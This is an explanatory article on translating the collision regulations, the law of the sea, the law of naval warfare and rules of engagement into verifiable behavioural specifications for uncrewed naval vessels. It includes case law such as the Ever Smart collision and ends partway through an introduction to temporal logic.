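# Specifying lawful behaviour for autonomous naval vessels

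## The rules an uncrewed naval vessel must follow

An uncrewed naval vessel is a craft that a navy operates with nobody aboard. A person elsewhere, the vessel's own software, or both may steer it. The collision regulations (COLREGs), an international convention of 1972, are the traffic rules for every vessel. The law of the sea determines where a state's ships may go, and in wartime the law of naval warfare adds rules on whom they may stop, capture or attack. Rules of engagement are a state's own orders to its forces about using force. These rules rely on human officers to read a situation and use their judgement. A navy that hands some of those decisions to software has to restate the rules in a form the software can follow, and somebody has to be able to check that the vessel obeyed them.

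An uncrewed naval vessel, armed with a gun and watched by a crew ashore, might spend the morning of a patrol heading north on the high seas at 12 knots. A merchant ship appears off its starboard bow, heading west. Under the collision regulations, the uncrewed vessel must keep out of the way because the other ship is on its starboard side, so it turns to starboard and passes behind. At noon it enters the territorial sea of a foreign state, the belt of water within 12 nautical miles of the coast. The law of the sea allows it to cross, provided that it gathers no intelligence and launches no drone.

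Suppose a fast boat on the high seas leaves a group of fishing vessels, turns towards the uncrewed vessel and ignores radio calls. If the two vessels' states are at peace, the crew ashore must judge whether the boat shows hostile intent, meaning that it is about to use force, and their rules of engagement specify who may make that judgement. If the states are at war, the law of naval warfare also applies, and a boat of the enemy's navy is generally a lawful target even if it threatens no one.

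These bodies of rules overlap. A boat that closes on a steady compass bearing is a collision risk under the traffic rules, but the same steady bearing may be a sign of attack, and the radar track alone is not enough to tell which it is.

### What navies operate, and how much the software decides

Ukraine's sea drones have probably seen the most combat. The article *From technology to law* credits them with sinking the Russian corvette Ivanovets, the landing ship Tsezar Kunikov and the patrol ship Sergey Kotov. In 2025 the press reported that drones of the Magura family had also shot down a Russian Mi-8 helicopter and a Su-30SM fighter, the first such kills. Many of the craft that Ukraine and Russia use are expendable. They carry explosives, and an operator steers them into a target.

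Vessels that stay at sea among merchant traffic depend far more on the traffic rules. *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* (Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues, 2025), a legal study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes uncrewed craft as an integral part of naval forces. Builders design many of them for surveillance and reconnaissance because they suit that work so well, and researchers are working on teams of uncrewed craft that share a network with crewed ships. The U.S. Navy's *The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022), which sets out the American reading of the law for officers, also lists mine clearance, anti-submarine warfare and strikes among the lawful uses. In 2023, Just Security's *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare Facilitates Interoperability* reported that the US Navy planned some 150 large uncrewed ships and submarines, and that its Task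 Force 59 was already watching Iran with a drone fleet in the Persian Gulf. The figure of 150 was an ambition at that date and is weak evidence of how many are at sea today.

Uncrewed naval vessels vary in how much they decide for themselves. Under remote control, a person gives each helm and engine order over a data link. Under supervised autonomy, the software chooses the manoeuvres while a person watches and can overrule it. Under full autonomy, nobody is watching, or nobody could intervene before the action is over. Fletcher and colleagues say that most current vessels keep some remote control, and they expect the legal questions to become harder as that control decreases.

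The level of autonomy is a property of each function more than of the vessel as a whole, since a vessel can steer itself while a person decides whether to fire. The level can also change suddenly, because a supervised vessel becomes fully autonomous when its data link drops. So a navy that never plans to send out a fully autonomous vessel still needs rules that software can follow on its own, at least until the link returns.

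### The collision regulations

Under Rule 1, the regulations apply to all vessels on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing vessels can navigate, though local authorities may make special rules for harbours and rivers. The current text, printed in *Navigation Rules* (2026) by the US ocean agency NOAA, defines a vessel as "every description of watercraft" usable for transport on water, and the definition does not mention a crew. The U.S. Navy accepts that the regulations apply to uncrewed systems that count as vessels, and its standing orders require those who operate naval craft to observe the regulations diligently.

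Some doubt remains about which uncrewed craft count as ships or vessels. Fletcher and colleagues compared the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand and found that all five treat uncrewed craft as ships or vessels in at least some situations. Britain registered 23 of them in 2021. They judged that this was not yet enough agreement to create a rule of customary international law, which comes from what states consistently do and accept as binding.

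Rule 1 makes two narrow allowances that matter to navies. A government may give warships and convoys extra lights, shapes and whistle signals, so long as other mariners are unlikely to mistake them for the standard ones. If a vessel of special construction or purpose cannot fully meet the requirements for lights, shapes or sound signals, its government may decide what counts as the closest possible compliance. A low hull without a proper mast might need this second allowance. Neither allowance changes the rules on steering, speed or look-out, so a warship must give way in the same situations as a tanker.

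Rules 4 to 10 apply in any visibility and cover look-out, safe speed, the assessment of collision risk, and conduct in channels and traffic lanes. Rules 11 to 18 apply only when one vessel can observe the other visually, and they include rules for the three basic encounters.

| Encounter | When it exists | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking (Rule 13) | One vessel comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam, the line straight out from its side | The overtaking vessel keeps clear until it is well past |
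| Head-on (Rule 14) | Two power-driven vessels meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses, with risk of collision | Both turn to starboard and pass port side to port side |
| Crossing (Rule 15) | The courses of two power-driven vessels cross, with risk of collision | The vessel with the other on its own starboard side keeps clear and, if it can, avoids crossing ahead |

The overtaking angle matches the arcs of the navigation lights. Each sidelight shines from dead ahead to 22.5 degrees behind the beam, and the sternlight covers the remaining 135 degrees, so a mariner who sees only a sternlight at night knows he is overtaking. This geometry is probably the easiest part of the regulations to turn into code.

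Overtaking and crossing create two roles. The give-way vessel must keep out of the way, and Rule 16 calls for "early and substantial action". The stand-on vessel must at first keep its course and speed, so that the other vessel can predict its movements. It may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not acting properly. When the two are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone, the stand-on vessel must do whatever will best help to avoid one. The regulations attach no distances to these stages, which is one of several points where their wording leaves room for dispute. When fog prevents the vessels from seeing each other, these roles do not apply, and Rule 19 requires both to act with caution.

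Rule 18 also ranks vessels by type. A power-driven vessel must keep out of the way of vessels that are sailing, fishing, out of control, or restricted in their ability to manoeuvre by their work. The rule book's list of such work includes mine clearance and launching aircraft, so an uncrewed minehunter would qualify while clearing mines. The list does not include operating without a crew. The U.S. Coast Guard says in its published answers on the rules that the master decides whether a vessel is restricted in this way and shows the matching lights or shapes. With no master aboard, a navy has to assign that decision to someone ashore or write it into the software.

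Under Rule 2 of the regulations, nothing excuses "any vessel, or the owner, master, or crew thereof" from the consequences of neglecting the rules or the ordinary practice of seamen. The U.S. Coast Guard says the rules assign responsibilities and give no rights of way, with one exception in US inland waters. It explicitly includes uncrewed craft in the duty to keep a look-out, which concerns the watching and listening more than who does it. Enforcement mostly comes after a collision, when a court apportions fault. Foreign authorities cannot arrest or inspect a warship, because it has sovereign immunity, so the pressure on a naval vessel to comply comes largely from its own service and from diplomatic protest.

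### The law of the sea and the law of naval warfare

The main text on where ships may go in peacetime is the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS). The United States has not ratified it but treats many of its provisions as customary law. On the high seas, all ships may move freely, with due regard for others. In a foreign territorial sea, they have a right of innocent passage, which means crossing without stopping unnecessarily or harming the coastal state's peace or security. The U.S. Navy holds that warships need neither permission nor prior notice, and that properly flagged uncrewed ships have the same right. It gives an exhaustive list of activities that make passage no longer innocent, including weapons practice, collecting information against the coastal state's defence, and launching any aircraft or military device.

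Much of that list is easy to program. For example, the vessel can lock its gun and keep its drone on deck when it reaches the boundary. Collecting information is harder to handle, because a vessel that steers itself must record its surroundings just to keep a look-out.

States owe these duties to one another, and the commander carries them out. A coastal state that doubts whether a passage is innocent should first explain its concern and give the ship a chance to clarify its intentions or correct its conduct. This procedure assumes that someone will answer the radio. The state may then order a warship to leave. States have treated uncrewed craft more harshly. China seized a US Navy underwater vehicle in 2016, and Iran seized two American surface vessels in 2022 and later released them. Fletcher and colleagues point out that a state that denies such craft are ships can argue that the convention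 does not protect them.

The rules change when an armed conflict begins, even if no one declares it. The U.S. Navy teaches that the law of armed conflict applies whenever a conflict exists in fact, and that the United States counts any hostile action between the armed forces of two states as a conflict, however brief. The Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025), by the naval lawyer James Kraska, reports a similarly low threshold but adds that it is unsettled whether the whole law of naval warfare applies from the first use of force. The vessel's sensors cannot detect this change, because a conflict may start with a shot fired a thousand miles away, and a shot fired at the vessel may come from a smuggler. People will therefore have to tell the software which legal regime applies.

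In peacetime, a warship may board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas only in a few situations. In an armed conflict between states, it may stop and search merchant ships to find out whether they serve the enemy, and may attack them under certain conditions. *UNCLOS during Armed Conflict* (Seta, 2025) explains that where the two sets of rules conflict, the law of naval warfare prevails as the more specific law, while the rest of UNCLOS continues to apply. The Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* says that only warships may exercise these wartime powers, and an uncrewed vessel may or may not meet the legal definition of a warship. The U.S. Navy adds that military personnel must direct and carry out these powers, whatever the platform.

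There is no authoritative text of this law to write into software. States have adopted no treaty devoted mainly to naval warfare since the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 and the Second Geneva Convention of 1949. Most of the rules are therefore customary, and lawyers have to infer them from what navies have done. Manuals matter because they put these rules into numbered paragraphs that a commander or programmer can use, although they are not binding by themselves.

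The two leading manuals disagree about whether the duty of due regard applies in wartime. Under the San Remo Manual of 1994, warring states should pay due regard to a neutral state's rights in its exclusive economic zone, the waters beyond its territorial sea where it controls fishing and other resources. *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, which the US Naval War College published in 2023 and revised in 2025, aims to state only existing law and treats due regard as a peacetime idea. Kraska, who co-wrote it, complained in Just Security that the older manual had mixed peacetime conservation into the law of war and noted that it does not address uncrewed ships. Seta takes a middle position, that the duty survives in wartime but with a different standard. A navy that programs a vessel to keep clear of neutral fishing grounds in wartime is in effect taking a side in this disagreement,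 and should do so knowingly.

This law binds states. It also holds national leaders, commanders and service members responsible for how they fight, and they can be prosecuted for war crimes. International courts have more limited jurisdiction, because UNCLOS lets states exclude disputes about military activities from compulsory settlement. Pentagon policy requires an authorised lawyer to review every new weapon before the military acquires it. The review does not have to foresee every possible use or misuse, but unforeseen uses and misuses account for much of the risk when software chooses its own actions.

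### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement come from the state. In the United States, the President and the Secretary of Defense issue them, and subordinate commanders add guidance for their own units. The U.S. Navy gives them three purposes: to guide deployed units on the use of force, to control the move from peace to combat, and to help planners. The rules combine law, national policy and the needs of the mission, and they may forbid what the law allows. For example, if the law permits an attack on an enemy supply ship, a government might still forbid it near a neutral port to keep a third country out of the war, and a commander might forbid it because the patrol's mission is to observe without being detected.

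Some of these orders depend on facts that a machine can establish. American forces on routine duties follow one set of standing rules inside US territorial waters and another outside, so the vessel can use its position to determine which set applies. The domestic rules forbid warning shots in US territorial waters, apart from listed exceptions.

The rules on self-defence are harder. American commanders always have the right and duty to defend their unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. The U.S. Navy defines hostile intent as "the imminent threat of the use of force". Whether a threat is imminent depends on all the facts known at the time, and anyone, however junior, may assess it. Forces should give a warning if time and circumstances permit. The response must be necessary. It must also be proportionate, which here means that it does no more than is needed to counter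 the threat decisively. In the law of armed conflict, proportionality means comparing the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage of an attack, so a programmer could easily build the wrong test.

Rules of engagement are orders that bind commanders and their subordinates, and a navy enforces them through its chain of command and military discipline. Other states have no standing to invoke them, and allies in the same operation may hold different legal positions on self-defence. Navies keep much of the detail secret, so in practice an examiner would have to come from inside the service.

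### What a behavioural specification contains

A behavioural specification states what a vessel must, may and must not do, precisely enough for someone to check the vessel's conduct against it. It needs conditions the vessel can measure, actions those conditions require or forbid, priorities for when duties conflict, and an instruction for cases of doubt. The merchant ship from the morning's patrol illustrates each of these.

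The usual measure of collision risk is the closest point of approach, the smallest distance the two vessels would reach if both held their course and speed. If r is the other ship's position relative to one's own and v is its relative velocity, the closest approach comes after a time t = −(r · v) / |v|², at a distance of |r + vt|. For example, the merchant ship might be 4 nautical miles east and 4.5 north of the uncrewed vessel, heading due west at 12 knots while the uncrewed vessel heads due north at the same speed. The closest approach would then be 0.35 nautical miles, about 650 metres, after 21 minutes.

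The regulations give no figure for deciding whether that is a risk of collision, and the U.S. Coast Guard confirms that they define no safe passing distance. Software needs a figure, so an engineer has to choose one, such as one nautical mile within the next half hour. The specification could then require a turn to starboard of at least 30 degrees, which is large enough for the other ship to notice, and forbid crossing ahead. An immediate turn of exactly 30 degrees would increase the passing distance to about 1.9 nautical miles and take the vessel behind the merchant ship. An examiner could use the recorded tracks to verify that the vessel met each of these requirements, but not whether one mile was the right number.

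Rules can also be built into a machine through a reward instead of a specification. A reward is a score that a program learns to raise by trial and error in simulation. Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*, built a risk measure from the closest point of approach and included the collision regulations in the reward. Such a reward steers the vessel towards good conduct on the whole but does not mark a particular manoeuvre as a breach, so an examiner would still want a separate statement of the rules to test the trained vessel against.

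The regulations state which rules take priority in some cases. The overtaking rule applies "notwithstanding anything contained in the Rules 4 through 18", and the rules on overtaking, narrow channels and traffic lanes take priority over the ranking of vessel types in Rule 18. Rule 2 ranks above these and allows a vessel to depart from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger. The order between the bodies of rules is also partly clear, since rules of engagement may narrow what the law permits but cannot widen it.

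The collision regulations often specify what a vessel must do when it is in doubt. A vessel unsure whether a risk of collision exists must assume that it does, and one unsure whether it is overtaking another vessel, or meeting one head-on, must assume that it is. An engineer can copy these defaults directly. American doctrine provides no such default for hostile intent, only the instruction to weigh all the facts. A specification for the evening's encounter still needs one, perhaps to hold fire, move away and call a person. Somebody in the chain of command must decide in advance how much danger to the vessel is acceptable under that default.

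## Where the collision regulations leave the answer open

The collision regulations set a default for cases of doubt on only three points, and the officer on watch has to judge the rest. Some rules refer to quantities without giving numbers, and the boundaries between some types of encounter are hard to identify at sea. The duty of good seamanship has no fixed content, and several definitions assume that people are aboard. A court can settle some of these points, but others have to be judged again for each ship encountered.

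### Quantities without numbers

Under Rule 6, a vessel must always go at a safe speed, one that lets it take "proper and effective action" and stop within an "appropriate" distance. The rule lists factors to consider, such as visibility, traffic and the vessel's own stopping distance, but gives no method for combining them. Under Rule 8, avoiding action must come in "ample time", be large enough for the other vessel to notice readily, and lead to passing at a "safe distance". Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning*, found Rules 6 and 8 so hard to quantify that they built their simulated vessel around Rules 14 to 16 instead. That only partly avoids the problem, since Rule 16 demands "early and substantial action", which is also hard to quantify.

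Rule 7 comes closer to a measurable test. A risk of collision exists if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel, its direction measured from north, "does not appreciably change". In the patrol's morning encounter, where the two vessels would pass about 650 metres apart, the merchant ship's bearing is 41.6 degrees at first, 40.6 after five minutes and 38.7 after ten. The rule does not specify whether one degree in five minutes, or three in ten, is an appreciable change. After fifteen minutes the bearing has moved by eight degrees and the answer is clearer, but the closest approach is then only six minutes away and the time for early action has mostly gone. A risk may also exist despite a clear change of bearing if the other vessel is very large, is towing or is close, so a limit on the rate of change would not be enough. Engineers have still proposed numerical thresholds, and the case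 for formal logic depends on them.

The rule that a vessel in doubt must assume a risk of collision is of limited help here. Assuming a risk brings the steering rules into force for both vessels, so one must give way and the other must hold its course. The stand-on vessel therefore loses its freedom to get out of the way early.

There is good reason to leave numbers out of the regulations, because they apply to dinghies with outboard motors as well as to supertankers. A stopping distance that is generous for a patrol craft would be too short for a loaded tanker. In *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited v Nautical Challenge Ltd* (Briggs and Hamblen, 2021), which concerned a collision off Jebel Ali, the UK Supreme Court also held that both amateur and professional mariners must be able to understand and apply the regulations.

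### One degree between giving way and standing on

Suppose an uncrewed vessel is heading north at 12 knots and a faster ship is closing on its starboard side, three nautical miles off. If the ship's relative bearing, measured clockwise from the uncrewed vessel's bow, is 112 degrees, the ship is crossing, and the uncrewed vessel must give way because the ship is to starboard. At 113 degrees, the ship is more than 22.5 degrees behind the beam, so it is overtaking and must give way, while the uncrewed vessel keeps its course and speed. The boundary of 112.5 degrees comes from the old division of the compass into 32 points. The treaty text of the earlier regulations, published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 1966), describes the same arc as ten points.

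The regulations define the line exactly, but one degree at three miles spans less than 100 metres. A ship making 18 knots on a course of about 330 degrees would stay on a relative bearing of 112 degrees until the two vessels met some 19 minutes later. If it were as long as the 320-metre tanker that Waltz and Okhrin simulated, it would fill about two degrees of the view from the uncrewed vessel, enough for its bow and stern to lie on opposite sides of the line. The relative bearing also shifts whenever waves swing the uncrewed vessel's bow. At night, an observer near the line may see a sidelight and the sternlight together, because the regulations' technical annex allows lights to fade out over as much as five degrees beyond their arcs.

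So those in charge of the two vessels can each be sure and still disagree. If the uncrewed vessel's sensors give 113 degrees and the other ship's officer estimates 111, each concludes that the other must give way, and both vessels keep their course and speed. If the errors are reversed, both give way. The uncrewed vessel might slow to let the ship pass ahead while the ship turns to port to pass behind, and the two manoeuvres would cancel out.

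Rule 13's "in any doubt" clause applies only to the vessel coming up from behind. It prevents both vessels from keeping their course and speed, provided that the officer on that vessel recognises the doubt; an officer who reads 111 degrees and trusts the reading will not be in doubt. A programmer can define doubt for a machine, for example as any bearing within the sensor's margin of error of 112.5 degrees. The vessel in front has no matching clause, so it is probably safest for it to act before either vessel becomes the give-way or stand-on vessel. Briggs and Hamblen confirmed that the crossing rules impose no duty until there is a risk of collision, so software that detects a ship near the 112.5-degree line at eight miles may still alter course freely.

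The software must also record how each encounter began, because under Rule 13 a later change of bearing does not turn an overtaking vessel into a crossing one. A ship that came up at 115 degrees and has drawn forward to 110 must still keep clear until it is well past. A program that classified each radar sweep afresh could swap the ships' roles halfway through the encounter. The rule does not specify the distance at which the encounter begins.

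The regulations give no figure for the boundary between head-on and crossing encounters. Rule 14 covers "nearly reciprocal" courses and a vessel seen "ahead or nearly ahead". Waltz and Okhrin, following earlier engineers, allowed five degrees either way for both. The doubt clause works well here because it makes both vessels turn to starboard. If the other ship is slightly to starboard, that is also the usual manoeuvre for a give-way vessel in a crossing. If it is slightly to port, the uncrewed vessel loses its stand-on role, but the ships still move apart because both turn to starboard. Lawyers still argue over the boundary. Clyde & Co's *High Court paves way for 100% apportionment of collision liability* (2023) describes a collision between the ships Apollo and Sydney in which Apollo's counsel argued for a head-on encounter because Sydney's bridge team had seen both of Apollo's sidelights.

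Engineers can make the gaps in the regulations worse. Suppose a vessel heading north at 14 knots is on a collision course with a boat three degrees to starboard of its bow, which is making 6 knots on a course of 190 degrees. By Waltz and Okhrin's criteria, the courses are too far from reciprocal for a head-on encounter and the bearing is too small for a crossing. The boat therefore falls into no category, although their separate measure of risk would still register it. The law does not have this gap. Briggs and Hamblen treat Rule 15 as covering every encounter on a steady bearing between power-driven vessels that is neither head-on nor overtaking. A programmer can do the same by classifying an encounter as crossing whenever it fails the other two tests.

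In *Towards A COLREGs Compliant Autonomous Surface Vessel in a Constrained Channel*, Meyers, McCord and colleagues (2022) sorted encounters by the difference in heading and applied the rules only to vessels in front of their craft. If "in front" means forward of the beam, the craft would not apply them to vessels in the last 22.5 degrees of the sector where it must give way. They also wrote that the regulations require overtaking on the right, but Rule 13 does not specify a side, as IALA COLREG's guide *Rule 13* notes.

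### How long the stand-on vessel must wait

Rule 17 first permits the stand-on vessel to act and later requires it to. The optional stage was a deliberate change, and the U.S. Coast Guard (1973) explained that the new text would allow the stand-on vessel to act somewhat earlier than the old text had. To tell when the optional stage has begun, the uncrewed vessel must judge what the other crew is doing. The start of the compulsory stage depends on how tightly the other ship can turn and how quickly it can stop, which the uncrewed vessel can only estimate from that ship's size and type.

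A vessel that acts in the optional stage of a crossing should also avoid turning to port for a vessel on its own port side, if circumstances allow. In the Sydney case, the judge, Sir Nigel Teare, accepted that later analysis might show a turn to port would have prevented the collision. He held that the rules did not allow that turn at the time, and that the circumstances as they appeared to the master justified his turn to starboard. An examiner who followed this approach would need both vessels' tracks and a record of what the software had detected at each moment.

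Even the stand-on vessel's duty to "keep her course and speed" allows some changes in both. In *The Taunton* (1928), an old sailing ketch crossing the Bristol Channel repeatedly changed heading to avoid being swept away by the tide, and the court held that it had kept its course. Lord Justice Scrutton explained that a vessel's course is the one it was going to take "for the object you had in view". The vessel may follow a bend in a river or stop for a pilot. Briggs and Hamblen add that this object must be reasonably apparent to the other vessel. A specification that allowed the stand-on vessel only five degrees of change would therefore prohibit some lawful conduct, while one with no limit would permit aimless wandering. The need for an apparent object is a problem for an uncrewed vessel on a search pattern, because nobody outside the navy can tell where it will turn next.

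### Good seamanship and permitted departures

Rule 2 requires the precautions of good seamanship in addition to the written rules, and permits departures from those rules in immediate danger. Briggs and Hamblen read both parts narrowly. They treat compliance with the rules as the first principle of good seamanship, so an officer cannot set a rule aside just because another action seems more seamanlike. A departure must be limited and pass a "stern test of necessity". They quote a textbook's requirement of clear proof that following the rule would have caused the danger.

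A programmer can use this as a priority: obey the written rule unless obeying it leads to immediate danger. But this priority does not supply the missing precautions. When the Court of Appeal in the same case asked its nautical advisers what prudent mariners would do near a channel entrance, they mentioned calling the other ship early by radio, asking the port about its intentions and approaching by way of the fairway buoy. The steering rules require none of these. The list would be different for another harbour, and surveys suggest that mariners differ too.

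### Words that assume people aboard

Rule 5 requires a look-out "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". On an uncrewed vessel, cameras and microphones are the obvious substitutes. The rules on crossing, overtaking and head-on encounters also depend on whether a camera image counts as sight, because they apply only when the vessels are in sight of one another. Rule 3 defines that as one being visible to the eye from the other. Briggs and Hamblen took this to exclude radar and the automatic identification system (AIS), by which ships broadcast their position and course, but they had no reason to consider cameras.

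A thermal camera may detect a ship through haze that the human eye cannot see through. If that counts as sight, the uncrewed vessel might treat itself as the stand-on vessel and hold its course. The officer on the other ship, who cannot see the uncrewed vessel, would be following Rule 19, under which there is no stand-on vessel. It would be safer to count two vessels as in sight only when the human eye could see one from the other. The Supreme Court has insisted that the rules must work on the basis of what both crews can observe, which supports that choice but does not settle the question.

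Rule 18 gives priority to two kinds of vessel that might be thought to include uncrewed craft. One is a vessel "not under command", which the official wording, printed by NOAA (2022), defines as one that "through some exceptional circumstance" cannot manoeuvre as the rules require. Despite the name, the definition depends on the ability to manoeuvre and not on whether a commander is aboard. An uncrewed vessel in working order can manoeuvre, and its lack of crew is part of its design rather than an exceptional circumstance, so on this wording it does not qualify. Like any other ship, it would qualify if its rudder or engine failed.

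It is harder to decide whether a vessel that has lost its data link is "not under command". If its software can still navigate competently, the vessel can keep out of the way of others. If not, the engine and rudder may still work, but nothing is directing them, and the definition seems to fit. One could still dispute whether a dropped link is "exceptional", as the definition requires, for a navy that expects one every week. The word does rule out leaving the two red lights of a vessel not under command on permanently, which would make nearly all other traffic keep clear.

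The list of work that makes a vessel "restricted in her ability to manoeuvre" is not exhaustive. Starpath's *Official US Inland Rules*, which prints the matching American text for inland waters, uses the words "not limited to" and lists surveying and underwater operations. An uncrewed craft that has to hold a straight line while towing a sonar can therefore claim this status on the same grounds as a crewed one. Having no crew is a weak reason to claim it, because that is not work and does not necessarily restrict the vessel's movements.

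### The Ever Smart and the Alexandra 1

On the clear night of 11 February 2015, the container ship Ever Smart was leaving Jebel Ali, in the United Arab Emirates, along a dredged channel less than 400 metres wide. Just beyond the seaward end, the loaded tanker Alexandra 1 was waiting for its pilot, who was still aboard the Ever Smart. The tanker was moving roughly east-south-east at about two knots, on a course that varied between 81 and 127 degrees. The Ever Smart came out at about 12 knots and slowed only to drop the pilot. The two ships were in sight of each other for 23 minutes and closed on a bearing that hardly changed.

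Both crews made mistakes. The tanker's master overheard port control telling a tug to pass a mile astern of a waiting tanker. He thought the message was for the Ever Smart, so he did not turn towards his own side of the channel entrance. The Ever Smart strayed onto the wrong side of the channel. Its pilot twice warned its master about the vessel to port, but the ship's radar plotting aid was tracking the pilot boat, and nobody on the bridge registered the tanker until very shortly before the impact, when the master asked what it was.

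The Ever Smart was on the tanker's starboard side, so the tanker had to keep clear if the crossing rules applied. The tanker's owners argued that they did not, because a vessel preparing to enter a narrow channel comes under Rule 9, which requires vessels in the channel to keep to the starboard side. They also argued that the tanker was not crossing because it had no steady course. Teare, the trial judge, accepted both arguments in 2017 and put 80% of the liability on the Ever Smart. The Court of Appeal agreed with him.

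In 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected both. It first considered the steady-course requirement, and noted that Rule 15 does not mention a course, whereas the neighbouring rules are precise about what triggers them. The danger comes from a steady bearing, which an officer can measure with a compass, while changes in another ship's course can be hard to see, particularly at night. Requiring a steady course would also leave some vessels on a collision course with no rule about which should keep clear. The judges thought it inherently safer for both crews to know this than for each to improvise. They gave the same answer for the stand-on vessel, although they did not need to decide that point.

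The crossing rules apply only where the crossing situation is reasonably apparent to those navigating. In *The Alcoa Rambler*, a wartime collision in Halifax harbour, anchored ships hid one vessel's hull until about 90 seconds before the impact. Nobody could have taken a series of bearings, so the crossing rules did not apply.

The judges distinguished vessels near the channel entrance by what they are doing. A vessel passing across the mouth on its way elsewhere is under the crossing rules. A vessel on its final approach, already adjusting its course to arrive on its own side of the channel, is under Rule 9. The Alexandra 1 was waiting to enter, and the judges held that a waiting vessel remains under the crossing rules. It could still stop or turn away, so there was no compelling need to displace the crossing rules. The test also had to be one that the other crew could apply, and an officer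 leaving the channel can see that a ship is lining up to enter but not that it intends to.

This reasoning is strong on principle but fits less well with precedent. Both lower courts had thought two earlier decisions supported the opposite conclusion, and the Supreme Court had to read several respected judges narrowly or disagree with them. Jackson (2022), in *The Application of the Collision Regulations*, still expects the judgment to become the leading authority and to be influential beyond England. The judgment does not bind American or other foreign courts.

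The ruling made the tanker the give-way vessel throughout but changed the division of liability only modestly. In *Nautical Challenge Ltd v Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited*, Teare recorded the new split in 2022 as 70:30 in the tanker's favour. According to Egalegal's short case note, *Nautical Challenge Ltd v Evergreen Marine (UK) Ltd*, the tanker had failed to give way, but the Ever Smart could have avoided the consequences by keeping a look-out.

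The parties agreed on the ships' tracks, which may be the most instructive fact for anyone writing a specification. Voyage data recorders had captured both ships' movements and the voices on their bridges, but experienced judges with the same complete record reached opposite conclusions about which ship had to give way.

### What a ruling can settle

Courts are good at settling how the rules fit together and what kind of evidence triggers them, but they cannot decide in advance how the words apply to the next encounter.

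| Open point | What a court can settle | What returns in each encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of collision | A steady bearing is enough, whatever the courses | Whether this bearing is changing "appreciably" |
| Crossing or overtaking | Little, since the text already puts the line at 112.5 degrees | Which side of the line the ship was on when the encounter began |
| Channel entrances | Rule 9 takes over only on the final approach | Whether this ship has begun its final approach |
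| Standing on | "Course" includes manoeuvres with an apparent purpose | When the other vessel's failure to act became apparent |
| Good seamanship | It does not override a written rule | Which precautions this place and traffic call for |
| Uncrewed craft | Whether a camera counts as sight, and whether a lost link is "exceptional" | Whether this vessel, with this fault, can still manoeuvre |

Case law slowly narrows the open questions in the right-hand column. In *The Contship Success* (1998), a ship turned across another's path in steps of 10 degrees, and the judge held that the steps were not clear enough to establish a new crossing course. A programmer can conclude that 10-degree steps were too small in that case, but not whether 20-degree steps would have been enough. New circumstances also raise questions about points that seemed settled. Quadrant Chambers (2022), a group of barristers,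 reports that the crossing rules were back before the Admiralty Court within about a year, over a collision between the gas carrier Wilforce and the bulk carrier Western Moscow in the Singapore Strait. According to the law firm Kennedys, the Wilforce side argued that a ship could not rely on the crossing rule when it had created the crossing itself.

A ruling can also replace one imprecise term with another. Since a 2021 ruling, the software on a vessel leaving a channel has had to recognise when an approaching ship is "shaping to enter". The programmer still has to choose how near the entrance that ship must be to qualify, and how closely its course must line up with the channel.

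## The case for writing the collision rules as formal logic

Probably the best argument for making the collision rules exact is that programmers already have to interpret them when they write software to avoid other ships. A computer cannot run on an imprecise rule, so a programmer must decide, for example, how near a ship must be to a channel to count as "shaping to enter", even if no one else can see that decision. Many engineers build these decisions into distance limits, imaginary obstacles around other ships, or the reward that a learning program is trained to increase. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, object that this often hides the interpretation and that such methods usually fail to capture the timing of the rules. They first write each rule as a logical formula, then build the software around it.

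If the collision rules are written as formulas, a program can check the recorded tracks of two ships against them and report whether the vessel complied, and by how much. If the vessel broke a rule, the examiner can find out which one and when. A mathematician can also prove that the steering software obeys the formulas in every situation that meets certain assumptions, which no number of test voyages could establish. Owners will need evidence of this kind because the MASS Code, the safety code for autonomous ships that the International Maritime Organization adopted in 2026, requires these ships to obey the collision regulations, though the code is not yet mandatory.

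Engineers have wanted machine-readable collision rules for some time. The British project MAXCMAS ("machine executable collision regulations for marine autonomous systems") ran from August 2015 to December 2017. Salter, a participant, wrote in *Codifying Good Seamanship into Machine Executable Rules* that the task was difficult because humans wrote the regulations "for the direction of human application". Rolls-Royce's *MAXCMAS success suggests COLREGs remain relevant for autonomous ships* (2018) announced that the £1.3 million project had shown that autonomous vessels could meet or even exceed the current rules. Solent University's project page, *MAchine eXecutable Collision regulations for Marine Autonomous Systems*, lists demonstrated behaviours including handling conflicting duties, coping with limited visibility and departing from the rules in extreme danger. These are the participants'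 own accounts. Those who favour formal logic want the rules stated separately from the software so that an outsider can check such claims.

### Always, eventually and until

Ordinary logic combines true or false statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if". That is enough to express "if the other ship is to starboard, give way", but not "give way in good time". Temporal logic adds operators for time. It treats a voyage as a series of moments, perhaps ten seconds apart, and three operators do most of the work:

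- **Always**, written G: G(p) is true if p holds at every moment from now on. "The vessel never collides" becomes G(not collides).
- **Eventually**, written F: F(p) is true if p holds at one or more moments from now on.
- **Until**, written U: p U q is true if p holds at every moment until q becomes true. A stand-on vessel keeps its course until the encounter is over.

A subscript limits the time, so F[0,130](p) means that p must hold at some moment in the next 130 seconds. Without a limit, a vessel could satisfy "eventually gives way" however late it turned. The operators can be nested, so G(if p, then F[0,130](q)) means that whenever p occurs, q must follow within 130 seconds.

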